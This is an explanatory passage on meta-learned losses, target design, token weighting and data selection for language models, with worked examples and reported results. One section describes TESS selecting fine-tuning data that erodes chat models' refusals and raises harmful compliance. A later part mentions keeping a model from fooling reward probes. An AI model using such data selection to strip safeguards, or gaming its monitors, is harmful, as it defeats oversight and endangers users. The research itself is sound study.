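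$$\min_\phi \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\bigl(\theta^*(\phi)\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta, \phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ is the inner objective and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ the outer one, usually the error on held-out examples. If the learned loss also judged the result, a loss of zero everywhere would win, so $\phi$ affects the outer objective only through the model it produces. By the chain rule, the meta-gradient is

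$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}$$

The factor $\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}/\partial\theta$ is an ordinary gradient. The difficult factor is $d\theta^*/d\phi$, which measures how the trained model would change if the loss changed slightly.

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, and half the demonstrations say 1 while the other half say 0. Put a weight $w$ on the ones and $1-w$ on the zeros:

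$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \tfrac{w}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1-w}{2}\,\theta^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}}{\partial \theta} = \theta - w$$

With equal weights, the minimum is 0.5. But suppose the outer objective is $\tfrac12(\theta - 0.4)^2$, which is lowest at 0.4. One inner step with a learning rate of 1 moves the parameter to $\theta - (\theta - w) = w$, wherever it started. The derivative of the updated parameter with respect to $w$ is therefore 1, and the meta-gradient at $w = 0.5$ is $(0.5 - 0.4) \times 1 = 0.1$. An outer step of size 1 sets $w$ to 0.4, and the next inner step moves the parameter to 0.4.

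The loss is still a squared error on the same demonstrations, and deleting a third of the 1s would have had the same effect. Nothing in the demonstrations favours 0.4, so the preference for that value came entirely from the outer objective.

### Four ways to get the outer signal

Researchers use four main methods to estimate the meta-gradient. All four give 0.1 in this example, but on real models they differ a lot in their weaknesses and in the compute and memory they use.

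The most direct method is to differentiate through the training run. An algorithm records every inner update, which researchers call unrolling, and applies the chain rule backwards through them. With an inner learning rate of $\alpha$ and $T$ steps, the example gives $d\theta_T/dw = 1 - (1-\alpha)^T$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the derivative is 0.1 after one step, 0.65 after ten and 0.995 after fifty. It is exact for the steps it covers, but the memory needed to compute it grows with the number of steps times the size of the model. Storing a thousand versions of a billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes about two terabytes, so researchers often unroll only a few steps.

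Implicit differentiation avoids storing the run. At a minimum of the inner loss the gradient is zero, and when $\phi$ changes, $\theta^*$ has to move so that the gradient stays zero. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}}{\partial \theta\, \partial \phi}, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}}{\partial \theta^2}$$

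In the example, $H = 1$ and the mixed derivative is −1, so $d\theta^*/dw = 1$. For a billion-parameter model, the Hessian $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to invert it exactly. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, approximate the inverse with the first few terms of the series $I + (I - H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$, without writing out $H$. They tuned millions of settings at once with a few times the compute of ordinary training. However, the formula assumes that the inner run has reached a minimum, and large language models rarely train that far. Lorraine and colleagues also found that fitting many settings requires a large validation set (the held-out data for the outer objective).

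A one-step gradient product keeps only the first term of that series, $I$, which is equivalent to unrolling a single step. If $\phi_i$ is the weight on example $i$, $g_i$ is that example's gradient and $g_{\text{out}}$ is the outer gradient after the step, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{\partial \phi_i} = -\alpha\; g_{\text{out}} \cdot g_i$$

An example should get more weight if its gradient points the same way as the outer gradient. At $\theta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the gradient is −0.5 for the ones, 0.5 for the zeros, and 0.1 for the outer objective. The derivative of the outer objective is therefore 0.05 with respect to the weight on the ones and −0.05 with respect to the weight on the zeros. Raising $w$ increases the weight on the ones and reduces the weight on the zeros, so the derivative with respect to $w$ is 0.1. This calculation takes little enough compute to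 be practical for large models, and V-pretraining, a recent method for language models, uses a similar product of gradients. The weakness of this approach is that it ignores everything after the next step.

Evolution strategies need no derivatives. They make random changes to $\phi$, train a model on each altered loss, and move $\phi$ towards the changes that worked best. In the example, $w = 0.6$ leads to an outer loss of 0.02 and $w = 0.4$ to zero, so the estimated slope is 0.02 divided by 0.2, or 0.1. The outer measure can be anything that produces a score, including accuracy, which has no useful gradient. But each candidate needs its own training run. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that evolutionary searches for losses typically test 25 to 100 candidates in each of 25 to 100 rounds. That is 625 to 10,000 runs, so researchers cut each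 one short, for example to 1,000 steps. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes a way to update $\phi$ after short stretches of a longer run without biasing the estimate. The estimates are still noisy, and the noise tends to get worse as $\phi$ gets more parameters.

### Short-horizon bias

Cutting the inner run short can change which loss looks best. In the example, the model might start at 0 with an inner learning rate of 0.1, and $w$ might be limited to values between 0 and 1. If the outer objective is computed after one step, the best choice is $w = 1$, because even that weight moves the model only to 0.1, and smaller weights leave it further from 0.4. But a full training run with $w = 1$ ends at 1, much further from 0.4 than the 0.5 that equal weights would give. If the outer objective is computed after ten steps,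 the best choice is $w = 0.61$, which is still worse than equal weights in a full run. The best weight falls to 0.40 only when the inner run lasts about fifty steps.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this effect by tuning the learning rate. They used a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others, with noisy gradients. A learning-rate schedule chosen to minimise the loss after 250 steps reduced it to 4.25. A greedy schedule, with each rate chosen to minimise the loss after the next step, ended at 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed rate.

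The greedy schedule fails because a lower learning rate immediately reduces the noise in the steep directions, so it always looks good one step ahead. But it also nearly stops progress in the shallow directions, where most of the later improvement would have come from. Wu, Ren and colleagues show that the greedy choice was optimal when there was no noise or when every direction was equally steep.

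The same thing happened with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps left a training loss more than a thousand times higher than one tuned for all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller. A learned loss can have the same problem even if it doesn't include an explicit learning rate, because multiplying a loss by two has nearly the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

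### Learned losses before large language models

In *Learning to Teach with Dynamic Loss Functions* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues trained a "teacher" network to set the loss for a "student" model at each step. The teacher received measures of progress such as the step number and the student's accuracy on training and held-out data. For image classification, it produced a table of coefficients linking each class to every other. Early in training, the coefficients encouraged the student to raise the probabilities of similar classes, such as otters and dolphins, together. Later, they encouraged it to separate those classes.

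For translation, the teacher gave each word in the vocabulary its own coefficient, an early form of learned token weight. The outer objective was BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. BLEU has no gradient, so training used its expected value under the student's output probabilities instead. Each update to the teacher required unrolling a new, complete training run of the student. On German-to-English translation, a small one-layer student improved from 27.28 BLEU with cross-entropy to 29.52, while a stronger Transformer student improved only from 34.01 to 34.80. The best hand-designed loss reached 34.46 with the Transformer, so less than half of the Transformer's gain was specific to learning the loss. In *L2T-DLN*, Hai, Pan and colleagues (2023) later gave the teacher a memory and information about the current state of the loss.

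A learned loss can also extract a training signal from data on which likelihood isn't defined. In *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to copy a task after one video of a person doing it. The video contains no robot actions whose likelihood could be maximised, so they used a small network as the inner loss, with the robot controller's internal activity during the video as its input. The outer objective, which tested how well the learned loss worked, was the likelihood of the correct actions in a separate robot demonstration of the same task. The system needed robot demonstrations only during this meta-training, not when it later learned a new task from a video.

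With unfamiliar objects, the robot succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at placing an object, 88.9% at pushing and 80.0% at picking up and placing. With a simpler learned loss that scored each video frame separately, the rates were 76.7%, 27.8% and 11.1%, presumably because one frame rarely shows what a person is trying to do. Preparation required roughly 600 to 1,300 robot demonstrations per type of task and as many human ones. Yu, Finn and colleagues also learned the controller's starting parameters, so the loss was not solely responsible for the results. They did not show that the robot could learn entirely new motions.

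In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn a loss that other models could reuse. Their loss was a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, trained by unrolling one inner step at a time. One experiment, in which the task was to find the frequency of a sine wave from points on it, shows why a learned loss might help even when the ordinary loss has the right optimum. Squared error is lowest at the true frequency but has many other local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. They trained the loss network using the distance to the true frequency as the outer objective. The resulting loss was smooth with a single minimum, and once trained it did not need the true frequency as an input. On simulated robot tasks, policies trained with their learned losses reached 80% of full performance with about a fifth of the samples needed by PPO, a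 standard reinforcement learning method.

Other researchers evolved loss functions. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) applied evolution strategies to a loss network that took an agent's recent history as input. Genetic programming instead evolves formulas by combining and altering expressions built from operations such as addition and logarithms. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a search over agents' update rules that discards the oldest candidates instead of the worst, so a rule that scored well once by luck dies out unless it keeps scoring well when retrained. More recently, researchers have begun using language models to generate candidate losses as programs.

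### Losses that change during training

The 2019 method fixes the loss before the main training run begins, and its short inner runs bias it towards losses that help early in training. In Adaptive Loss Function Learning (AdaLFL), Raymond and colleagues instead keep adjusting the loss while the model trains. After each model update, they measure the cross-entropy on held-out data (or the squared error, when the task is to predict a number), differentiate it through that update, and change the loss network slightly. They never reset the model to its starting point. In the example with a learning rate of 0.1, an ideal version of this method would keep $w$ at 1 for the first four steps, reduce it as the model approached 0.4, and then hold it at 0.4.

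AdaLFL was tested on 12 combinations of task and model, with ten runs of each, and beat the standard loss in all 12. The table gives test error in percent for four image classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Task and model | Cross-entropy | Loss learned in advance | Learned learning rate | AdaLFL |
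|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71 | 8.83 | 8.66 | 7.88 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30 | 10.15 | 6.72 | 8.35 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet 28-10 | 30.46 | 31.08 | 22.88 | 26.68 |
| SVHN, WideResNet 16-8 | 5.12 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.41 |

The learned learning rate is a control that keeps ordinary cross-entropy and adapts only the learning rate, by the same procedure. It did better than AdaLFL in three of the 12 comparisons, including the only CIFAR-100 test. Raymond and colleagues suggest that the fixed learning rates they took from earlier work were poor for those models. If so, some of AdaLFL's gain over cross-entropy may also come from changing the scale of the loss, which adjusts the learning rate indirectly. The cross-entropy baseline in the table used no learning-rate schedule. In *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, Meng and Pei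 (2026) report 92.5% accuracy, or 7.5% error, on CIFAR-10 for cross-entropy with two scheduled cuts to the learning rate. This is slightly better than AdaLFL's 7.88% error, and they used a ResNet-32, which has far fewer parameters than a ResNet-18 despite having more layers.

AdaLFL is also slow. Training on CIFAR-100 took 50.5 hours, compared with 8.8 for cross-entropy, so a developer could have tried five hand-made schedules in the same time. Raymond and colleagues argue that the 8.8 hours leave out the human effort of tuning, and that updating the loss every 100 to 1,000 steps would shorten training.

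Adapting the loss during training helped more than unrolling more inner steps to learn it in advance. On CIFAR-10 with AllCNN-C, unrolling 20 steps instead of one reduced the error from 10.15% to 9.74% for the loss learned in advance, while AdaLFL, which adapts the loss during training, reached 8.35%. But 20 steps is a tiny part of a 100,000-step run, so this result is weak evidence about how much unrolling far more steps could help.

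Each AdaLFL update still optimises only one step ahead, which should make it vulnerable to the bias that ruined the greedy schedules. When Wu, Ren and colleagues tested online tuning with a five-step horizon, the learning rate quickly fell to almost nothing. AdaLFL may have done better in 2025 because its outer learning rate is only 0.00001, so it optimises the short-term objective very slowly. On handwritten digits, its error was 1.91% with an outer rate of 0.1 and 0.91% with the usual setting. Wu, Ren and colleagues had warned that weak outer optimisation can hide a bad outer objective, and that relying on it makes tuning the outer loop an indirect way of tuning the learning rate.

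Several of the learned losses penalised severe mistakes heavily at first and more mildly later, which makes the model less sensitive to outliers late in training. DEFT's hand-made rule changed in a similar direction on maths. Other learned losses flattened out near the end, which effectively stopped training.

### Networks, formulas and coefficients

Learning a loss requires choosing which losses the search can reach. A fixed formula with a few learned coefficients is the easiest to fit and interpret, but it rules out most other losses. In the example, no weight between 0 and 1 can produce a model that outputs 1.2. Raymond and colleagues also ran their online method with polynomials in place of the loss network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error was 11.33% for a quadratic and 13.09% for a cubic, both worse than plain cross-entropy. The cubic did slightly better than the loss network on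 SVHN and two small regression tasks.

A neural network can represent many more shapes of loss function, including bad ones. The final layer of the network that Bechtle and colleagues used turns strongly negative values into roughly zero, which can leave large flat regions where the model gets almost no gradient. Raymond and colleagues had to redesign the network's activation functions to prevent this.

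Evolved formulas are flexible too, and people can read them. Several had the strange feature that the loss began to rise again as the predicted probability of the correct class approached 1. Analysis showed that this resembles label smoothing, an existing technique that discourages overconfidence by training the model towards a probability slightly below 1. Christian Raymond's thesis, *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), turned this finding into a new hand-written method, sparse label smoothing. The drawback of evolved formulas is that they are hard to search for, because gradient descent can't change one formula's structure into another. A compromise is to evolve the structure and fit its constants by gradient descent.

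The more flexible a learned loss is, the more it depends on the outer objective. Meng and Pei evolved a loss network without any real data, by generating random predictions and rewarding the network for giving a higher loss whenever the correct class had a lower probability $p$. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained with this loss beat one trained with cross-entropy by 1.4 percentage points. But every loss that falls as $p$ rises, including $-\log p$ and $-p$, puts predictions in the right order, so the ordering alone can't favour one of them. Their smoothed version of the score also improves when the gaps between losses get bigger, which favours a larger scale and so, in effect, a higher learning rate. It is therefore hard to credit the gain to a better-shaped loss.

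The inputs to a learned loss limit it as much as its form does. For each class, AdaLFL's network takes only the predicted probability and whether that class is correct. On text, a loss like this would have trouble distinguishing a typo from a new name, as hand-made losses do. The translation coefficients of Wu, Tian and colleagues could differ between words, but each word had the same coefficient in every sentence. To do better, a loss for language needs the context or the model's internal state as an input, but then a person can no longer check the loss by plotting it as a curve.

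## Learned targets and token weights for language models

Researchers who want a learned loss that can use context usually keep cross-entropy and add an algorithm, often a second network, that chooses what it applies to. The loss at position $t$ then has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,w_t \sum_v q_t(v) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_v} = w_t\,\bigl(p_v - q_t(v)\bigr)$$

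where $q_t$ is the target distribution and $w_t$ is the token weight. Ordinary training sets $w_t = 1$ and puts all of $q_t$ on the token that occurred. A learned target changes the direction in which the logits move. A learned weight changes how far they move, and reverses the movement if it is negative.

### A network that designs the targets

Developers usually adjust the pretraining objective by hand between runs. In *Pre-training isn’t bitter enough*, Ke and Fanti (2026) criticise this practice using Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. They argue that pretraining follows this lesson in how it fits the model but not in what the model is trained to predict, which people still choose outside the training loop.

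*Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) introduces an alternative, V-pretraining, in which a small designer network chooses the targets while the language model (the learner) trains. Ke and Fanti test it on continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model. The learner trains on worked maths solutions, and the designer gets feedback from a separate set of 1,024 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems.

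For each token, the designer considers a short list of candidates, typically the token that occurred and the 63 others to which the learner gives the highest probability. It outputs a distribution $r_t$ over the list and a mixing number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 0.5. The target is

$$q_t(v) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{1}[v = x_t] + \alpha_t\, r_t(v)$$

so the token that occurred always keeps at least half of the probability. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third one occurred. Suppose the first is a synonym of the third, and the designer sets $\alpha_t = 0.4$ and splits $r_t$ equally between those two. The target is then 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and the gradient is 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Training now pushes the synonym down less than before.

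The designer learns which targets are useful by comparing two gradients. The feedback problems give $g_{\text{down}}$, the gradient of the learner's loss on their solutions. The training text with the proposed targets gives $g_{\text{pre}}$. If the learner takes a small step of size $\eta$ on the training text, its loss on the feedback problems falls by approximately

$$\eta\; g_{\text{down}} \cdot g_{\text{pre}}$$

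Ke and Fanti call the product $g_{\text{down}} \cdot g_{\text{pre}}$ the value of the targets and train the designer to increase it. This is the one-step gradient product described earlier, applied to targets instead of example weights. To save computation, they typically compute it only for the learner's last two layers and update the designer once every eight learner steps.

After each designer update, the algorithm recomputes the targets and applies a stop-gradient, so they stay constant while the learner takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the maths text. The learner never trains directly on GSM8K solutions, but it receives some information about them through the targets.

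The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model solved at the first attempt. Both methods had the same training time.

| Learner | Standard targets | V-pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (single run) | 22.20 | 29.60 | 7.40 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 19.15 | 22.67 | 3.52 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 56.48 | 58.98 | 2.50 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 65.26 | 66.17 | 0.91 |

The paper's table labels the first row as MATH, a harder benchmark, but its text describes the result as GSM8K. The gains shrink as the models get larger. Ke and Fanti suggest this is because larger models already learn more of the relevant maths from ordinary next-token prediction. Larger models also have fewer errors left to fix. As a share of the remaining errors, the three Qwen1.5 gains are 4.4%, 5.7% and 2.6%, so the decline isn't steady. The gain at 7 billion parameters is smaller than the baseline's standard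 deviation of 1.06 points, so there is little evidence that the method helps at that size.

In controls on the 4-billion-parameter model, Ke and Fanti found that replacing the feedback gradient with random vectors gave 54.31 and spreading part of the target evenly over the candidates gave 54.58, both worse than standard targets. Self-distillation, which takes the soft targets from the learner's own predictions, reached 57.61, so nearly half of the gain is available without any feedback. When they removed text resembling GSM8K and MATH problems from the training data, the gain fell from 2.50 points to 0.80. A test of single steps gave more direct evidence that the value estimate is informative, because the predicted fall in the loss on held-out GSM8K problems had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual fall.

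The feedback can also weaken a small model's general knowledge. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 38.08 to 35.01, while the two larger models' scores barely changed. In a run that combined feedback from maths, coding and general instructions, the GSM8K score rose by about one point and the MMLU score by 0.27, but coding scores did not rise.

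In a comparison on another collection of maths problems, V-pretraining scored higher than SFT with similar or greater computing time. SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored highest but used more computation. None of these comparisons includes the simplest alternative, fine-tuning the learner on the 1,024 feedback problems, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from designing targets and how much from simply having relevant examples.

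### Learning which tokens matter

Token weights have a longer history. Hu, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford (2023) tried to keep language models up to date by fine-tuning them on a stream of news articles and other documents. In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, they found that ordinary fine-tuning barely improved the models' answers to questions about the documents. They attributed this to how NLL distributes its gradient. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest", an out-of-date model may already find "Rishi" fairly likely, because Sunak was well known before taking office. "Reports" gets a low probability because almost any word can start a sentence, so the uninformative word produces the larger gradient. A hand-made loss like $-p$ would help in this case, but it would also ignore a name that the model had never seen.

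Their method, CaMeLS, trains a weighting network $w_\phi$ that reads the document and gives each token a weight. The inner step updates a language model on the weighted document $x$, and the outer loss tests the updated model on a question $q$ with answer $a$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_t w_\phi(x)_t \bigl(-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\log p_{\theta'}(a \mid q) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$$

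The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated web text before and after the update, so it penalises side effects. Hu and colleagues ran six consecutive updates on different documents before computing the outer loss, because one update poorly approximates thousands.

The weighting network and the model used to train it were both versions of DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. Without further training, the network also helped update GPT-J, which is more than 70 times larger. On three collections of news and Wikipedia text, models learned more with CaMeLS than with uniform weights or either of two hand-made schemes, one that trained only on spans likely to contain facts and one that favoured distinctive words.

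Most learned weights were either high or close to zero, and proper nouns and numbers were the most likely to have high weights. Rounding every weight to one of two values only slightly reduced the benefit. Replacing each weight with the average for its part of speech removed most or all of the benefit, so the network had learned more than a preference for names and numbers. The method needs documents that come with questions and answers, which can be expensive to collect. It also did not prevent forgetting, as every method tested gradually made the model worse at unrelated questions.

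More recent work applies token weights to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model evaluates every token. Plain distillation raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates more highly than the student does, and lowers the others. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, object that some of the teacher's preferences concern style or length and do nothing for correctness. If $\ell_t$ is the distillation loss on token $t$ and $J$ is the expected reward from a program that checks answers, they want the weights that solve

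$$\max_w \; J\bigl(\theta^*(w)\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t w_t\, \ell_t(\theta)$$

Reward-Aligned Distillation (RAD) approximates this with one look-ahead step per batch. It gives every token the same initial weight $c$ and takes a temporary training step to reach parameters $\theta^+$. The temporary student then answers a separate set of problems, and the rewards provide an estimate of the gradient $\nabla J$. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the score of each token and its new weight are

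$$I_t = -\eta\; \nabla J(\theta^+) \cdot \nabla \ell_t(\theta), \qquad w_t = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(c + \gamma I_t,\; c-1,\; c+1\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ is a learning rate for the weights. RAD then discards the temporary step and trains the original student with the new weights. With $c = 0$ and $\gamma = 10$, a score of 0.03 leads to a weight of 0.3, and a score of −0.2 leads to a weight of −1, the lowest that clipping allows. The student then moves in the opposite direction from the one plain distillation would choose for that token.

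The table gives average accuracy over six sets of competition maths problems. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier. All the trained students generated the same number of responses during training.

| Student | Untrained | GRPO | Plain distillation | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.39 | 24.51 | 31.05 | 39.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.38 | 57.29 | 53.09 | 59.80 |

RAD also did well on coding, bringing OLMo3-7B to 58.67%, compared with 52.27% for GRPO. But with the same number of responses, RAD took longer than GRPO, at 16.7 hours against 5.1 on the smaller maths student and 26.8 against 14.8 on the larger one. RAD-Simple, a version that skips the temporary step and reuses the student's existing responses, reached 38.42 and 60.84 on the two maths students with the same number of responses, though it took nearly twice as long as RAD on the smaller one.

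On four of the maths sets, the smaller student scored 32.71% with RAD. Shuffling the weights within each response reduced this to 6.35%, below the untrained model's 8.23%, so it matters which token gets which weight. Banning negative weights instead reduced the score to 25.00%, about what plain distillation achieved with twice as many updates (25.42%). Most of RAD's advantage in this test therefore depended on negative weights, which a developer can't imitate by selecting or repeating examples.

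The main experiments used $c = 0$. Each token moves the student along $-w_t \nabla \ell_t$, and $w_t$ is computed from $\nabla \ell_t$. At $c = 0$, reversing the sign of the teacher's signal on a token would change the sign of both factors and leave the update the same. The reward therefore determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher affects only the size of the change. This makes RAD at $c = 0$ closer to reinforcement learning with extra information about which tokens matter than to imitating a teacher. Starting from $c = 1$ keeps the teacher's direction as the default. Chen and colleagues found that this learned faster but could end at a lower score.

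RAD computes new weights for every batch, then discards them. *MetaOPD* (2026) instead trains a network to produce the weights for on-policy distillation, with the student's NLL on reference solutions as the outer objective. The weights are therefore judged by likelihood, and get little credit for a correct solution that looks unlike the reference. *VCORE* (2025) calculates token weights for SFT without a weighting network, using a closed-form expression based on how well gradients align.

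### Learning which examples to keep

The same approach works for whole examples, where learning the weights amounts to learning which data to use. In *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) train a weighting model during pretraining. They judge it by the language model's performance on held-out text, because it could lower the training loss without improving the language model.

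Using held-out data is not enough if the outer loss has the wrong form. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, wanted a selection network that could learn from a small dataset and then score examples it had never seen. They started from ScaleBiO, an existing method that compares two copies of a language model. One copy trains on the candidate data, and the other also trains on a small validation set that shows the desired behaviour. Let $\Delta_i$ be the first copy's loss on example $i$ minus the second copy's. A high $\Delta_i$ means that learning the desired behaviour also helped with example $i$, so the example is probably relevant. The obvious loss for the selection network is

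$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i w_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

which rewards high weights on relevant examples. Suppose three examples have $\Delta$ values of 3, 2 and 1 and start with equal weights. The weighted average is 2, so training raises the first weight, lowers the third and leaves the second alone. As the first weight grows, the average rises above 2, and training starts to lower the second weight too. In the end almost all the weight is on the first example, and the network no longer distinguishes the second from the third.

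Du and colleagues also show that, in a simple one-layer network, this loss keeps favouring easily learned features after the network has largely fitted them. In one experiment, they added a misleading cue to the training data and reversed it in new data. Late in training, the network classified only 46% of the new examples correctly.

The replacement, TESS, trains the selection network to predict $\Delta_i$ directly, with a squared error. Each example then has its own target, so examples don't compete for weight. TESS is barely bilevel any more, because it trains the two language models first, freezes them, and then fits the selection network by ordinary regression. In the experiment with the misleading cue, accuracy on new examples rose to 85%.

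Fine-tuning on apparently harmless instructions can weaken a chatbot's refusals. In their main test, Du and colleagues examined whether a selection network could find the examples responsible. The validation set contained 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models on the 1,000 examples that the network rated lowest and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests. A higher compliance rate meant the network was better at finding damaging data.

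Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples gave an average rate of 29.3%, compared with 42.6% for examples chosen by the best hand-made rule and 53.6% for those chosen by TESS. TESS still reached 48.5% when its selection network had trained on a different dataset from the one it scored. Networks trained with the losses from two earlier methods reached 23.9% and 25.8%, worse than random selection. The experiment shows that TESS can find damaging examples, but it doesn't measure how safe a model would be after training on the rest.

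TESS also helped choose useful data. After training on a random 50,000 examples from a large instruction dataset, it selected examples from the full dataset for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on maths. The fine-tuned model averaged 23.9% on GSM8K, compared with 21.3% using the best hand-made selection rule and 15.2% using random selection. On a coding test, the gain over random selection was only about one point.

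### Training a model to learn more from each step

All of these methods adjust what the model trains on or how strongly. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, keep the ordinary loss and instead change the model so that it learns more from each gradient step. They do this because a language model usually makes much better use of a fact in its prompt than of the same fact learned from a single fine-tuning step. For example, a model can answer questions about a toy's price if its prompt includes the sentence "The toy costs \$10", but it often can't after one training step on that sentence.

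Let $c$ be a passage, $q$ a question about it and $\theta_0$ the original model. They look for parameters $\theta$ such that one plain NLL step on the passage has the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(c,q)} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(c, \theta)$$

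The last term in the objective preserves general language ability. The method needs no answer labels, because it uses the original model's prompted predictions as targets. In the experiments, training with correct answers as targets gave very similar results.

The experiments used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the model was 87.7% accurate with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% accurate after one ordinary training step on the passage. In the version with correct answers, this preparation raised accuracy after one step to 58.6%. Restricting the changes to a small set of added low-rank parameters raised it further, to 72.0%, perhaps because the restriction reduced overfitting. On a task of continuing Wikipedia text, accuracy after one step rose from 29.1% to 37.2%, compared with 43.0% with prompting. The model also improved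 on the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail when asked about B.

The method uses a lot of memory because it has to differentiate through the inner step for every example in a batch. Part of the gain may come from knowledge acquired during preparation, since the prepared model could answer some questions before it trained on the relevant passage. But the passages and the inner loss were the same for the prepared and unprepared models. How much a model learns from a likelihood step therefore depends on its starting parameters as well as on the loss and the data, which both sides of the argument about likelihood tend to overlook.

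### Choosing what an example teaches

A token weight can't separate two lessons when the same tokens teach both. For example, when a model trains on correct maths answers written in Spanish, most tokens teach both Spanish and maths. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what a network's internal activity represents), wants to separate such lessons inside the gradient. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes this programme, which he calls intentional design, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026).

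In McGrath's example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder describes the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, each with a label such as "pirate speech". The inner product of a feature's direction with the gradient, weighted by how active the feature is, shows roughly how much the example would strengthen or weaken that feature. A developer could then keep the part of the update that concerns maths and reject, or even reverse, the part that concerns pirate speech.

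McGrath says that the obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient, eventually fails. The training text is still full of pirate speech, so producing it still lowers the loss, and the model learns another way to represent it. He writes that some algorithms avoid the problem by not working against gradient descent, but he gives no measurements for the pirate example. He calls the example a toy and notes that a developer could solve it in other ways, such as generating the same solutions without the pirate speech. Intentional design is attractive because it would work on each example during training and would need no extra data.

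McGrath imagines a language model that monitors what each example is about to teach and selects what to keep according to a written constitution. He acknowledges that Goodfire's current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours, that existing tools capture only part of how networks represent concepts, and that a feature's meaning can drift during training.

*Features as Rewards*, the first result Goodfire published under this programme, is more conventional. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect false claims and to judge attempts to correct them. Google's Gemini 2.5, with web search, provided the labels. The probes' scores served as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning of Gemma-3-12B, an open model. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward by changing its internal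 activity to mislead them.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only about 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer of them. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which kept it from building on its earlier mistakes, and 12.5 came from the corrections themselves. Without the reinforcement learning, inserting corrections had an effect of 24.9 points on later text. This is decent evidence that a model's internal activity can supply a reward that takes little compute, even for factual accuracy, which is hard to check. The experiment doesn't test whether a developer can choose which lessons a model learns from an example.

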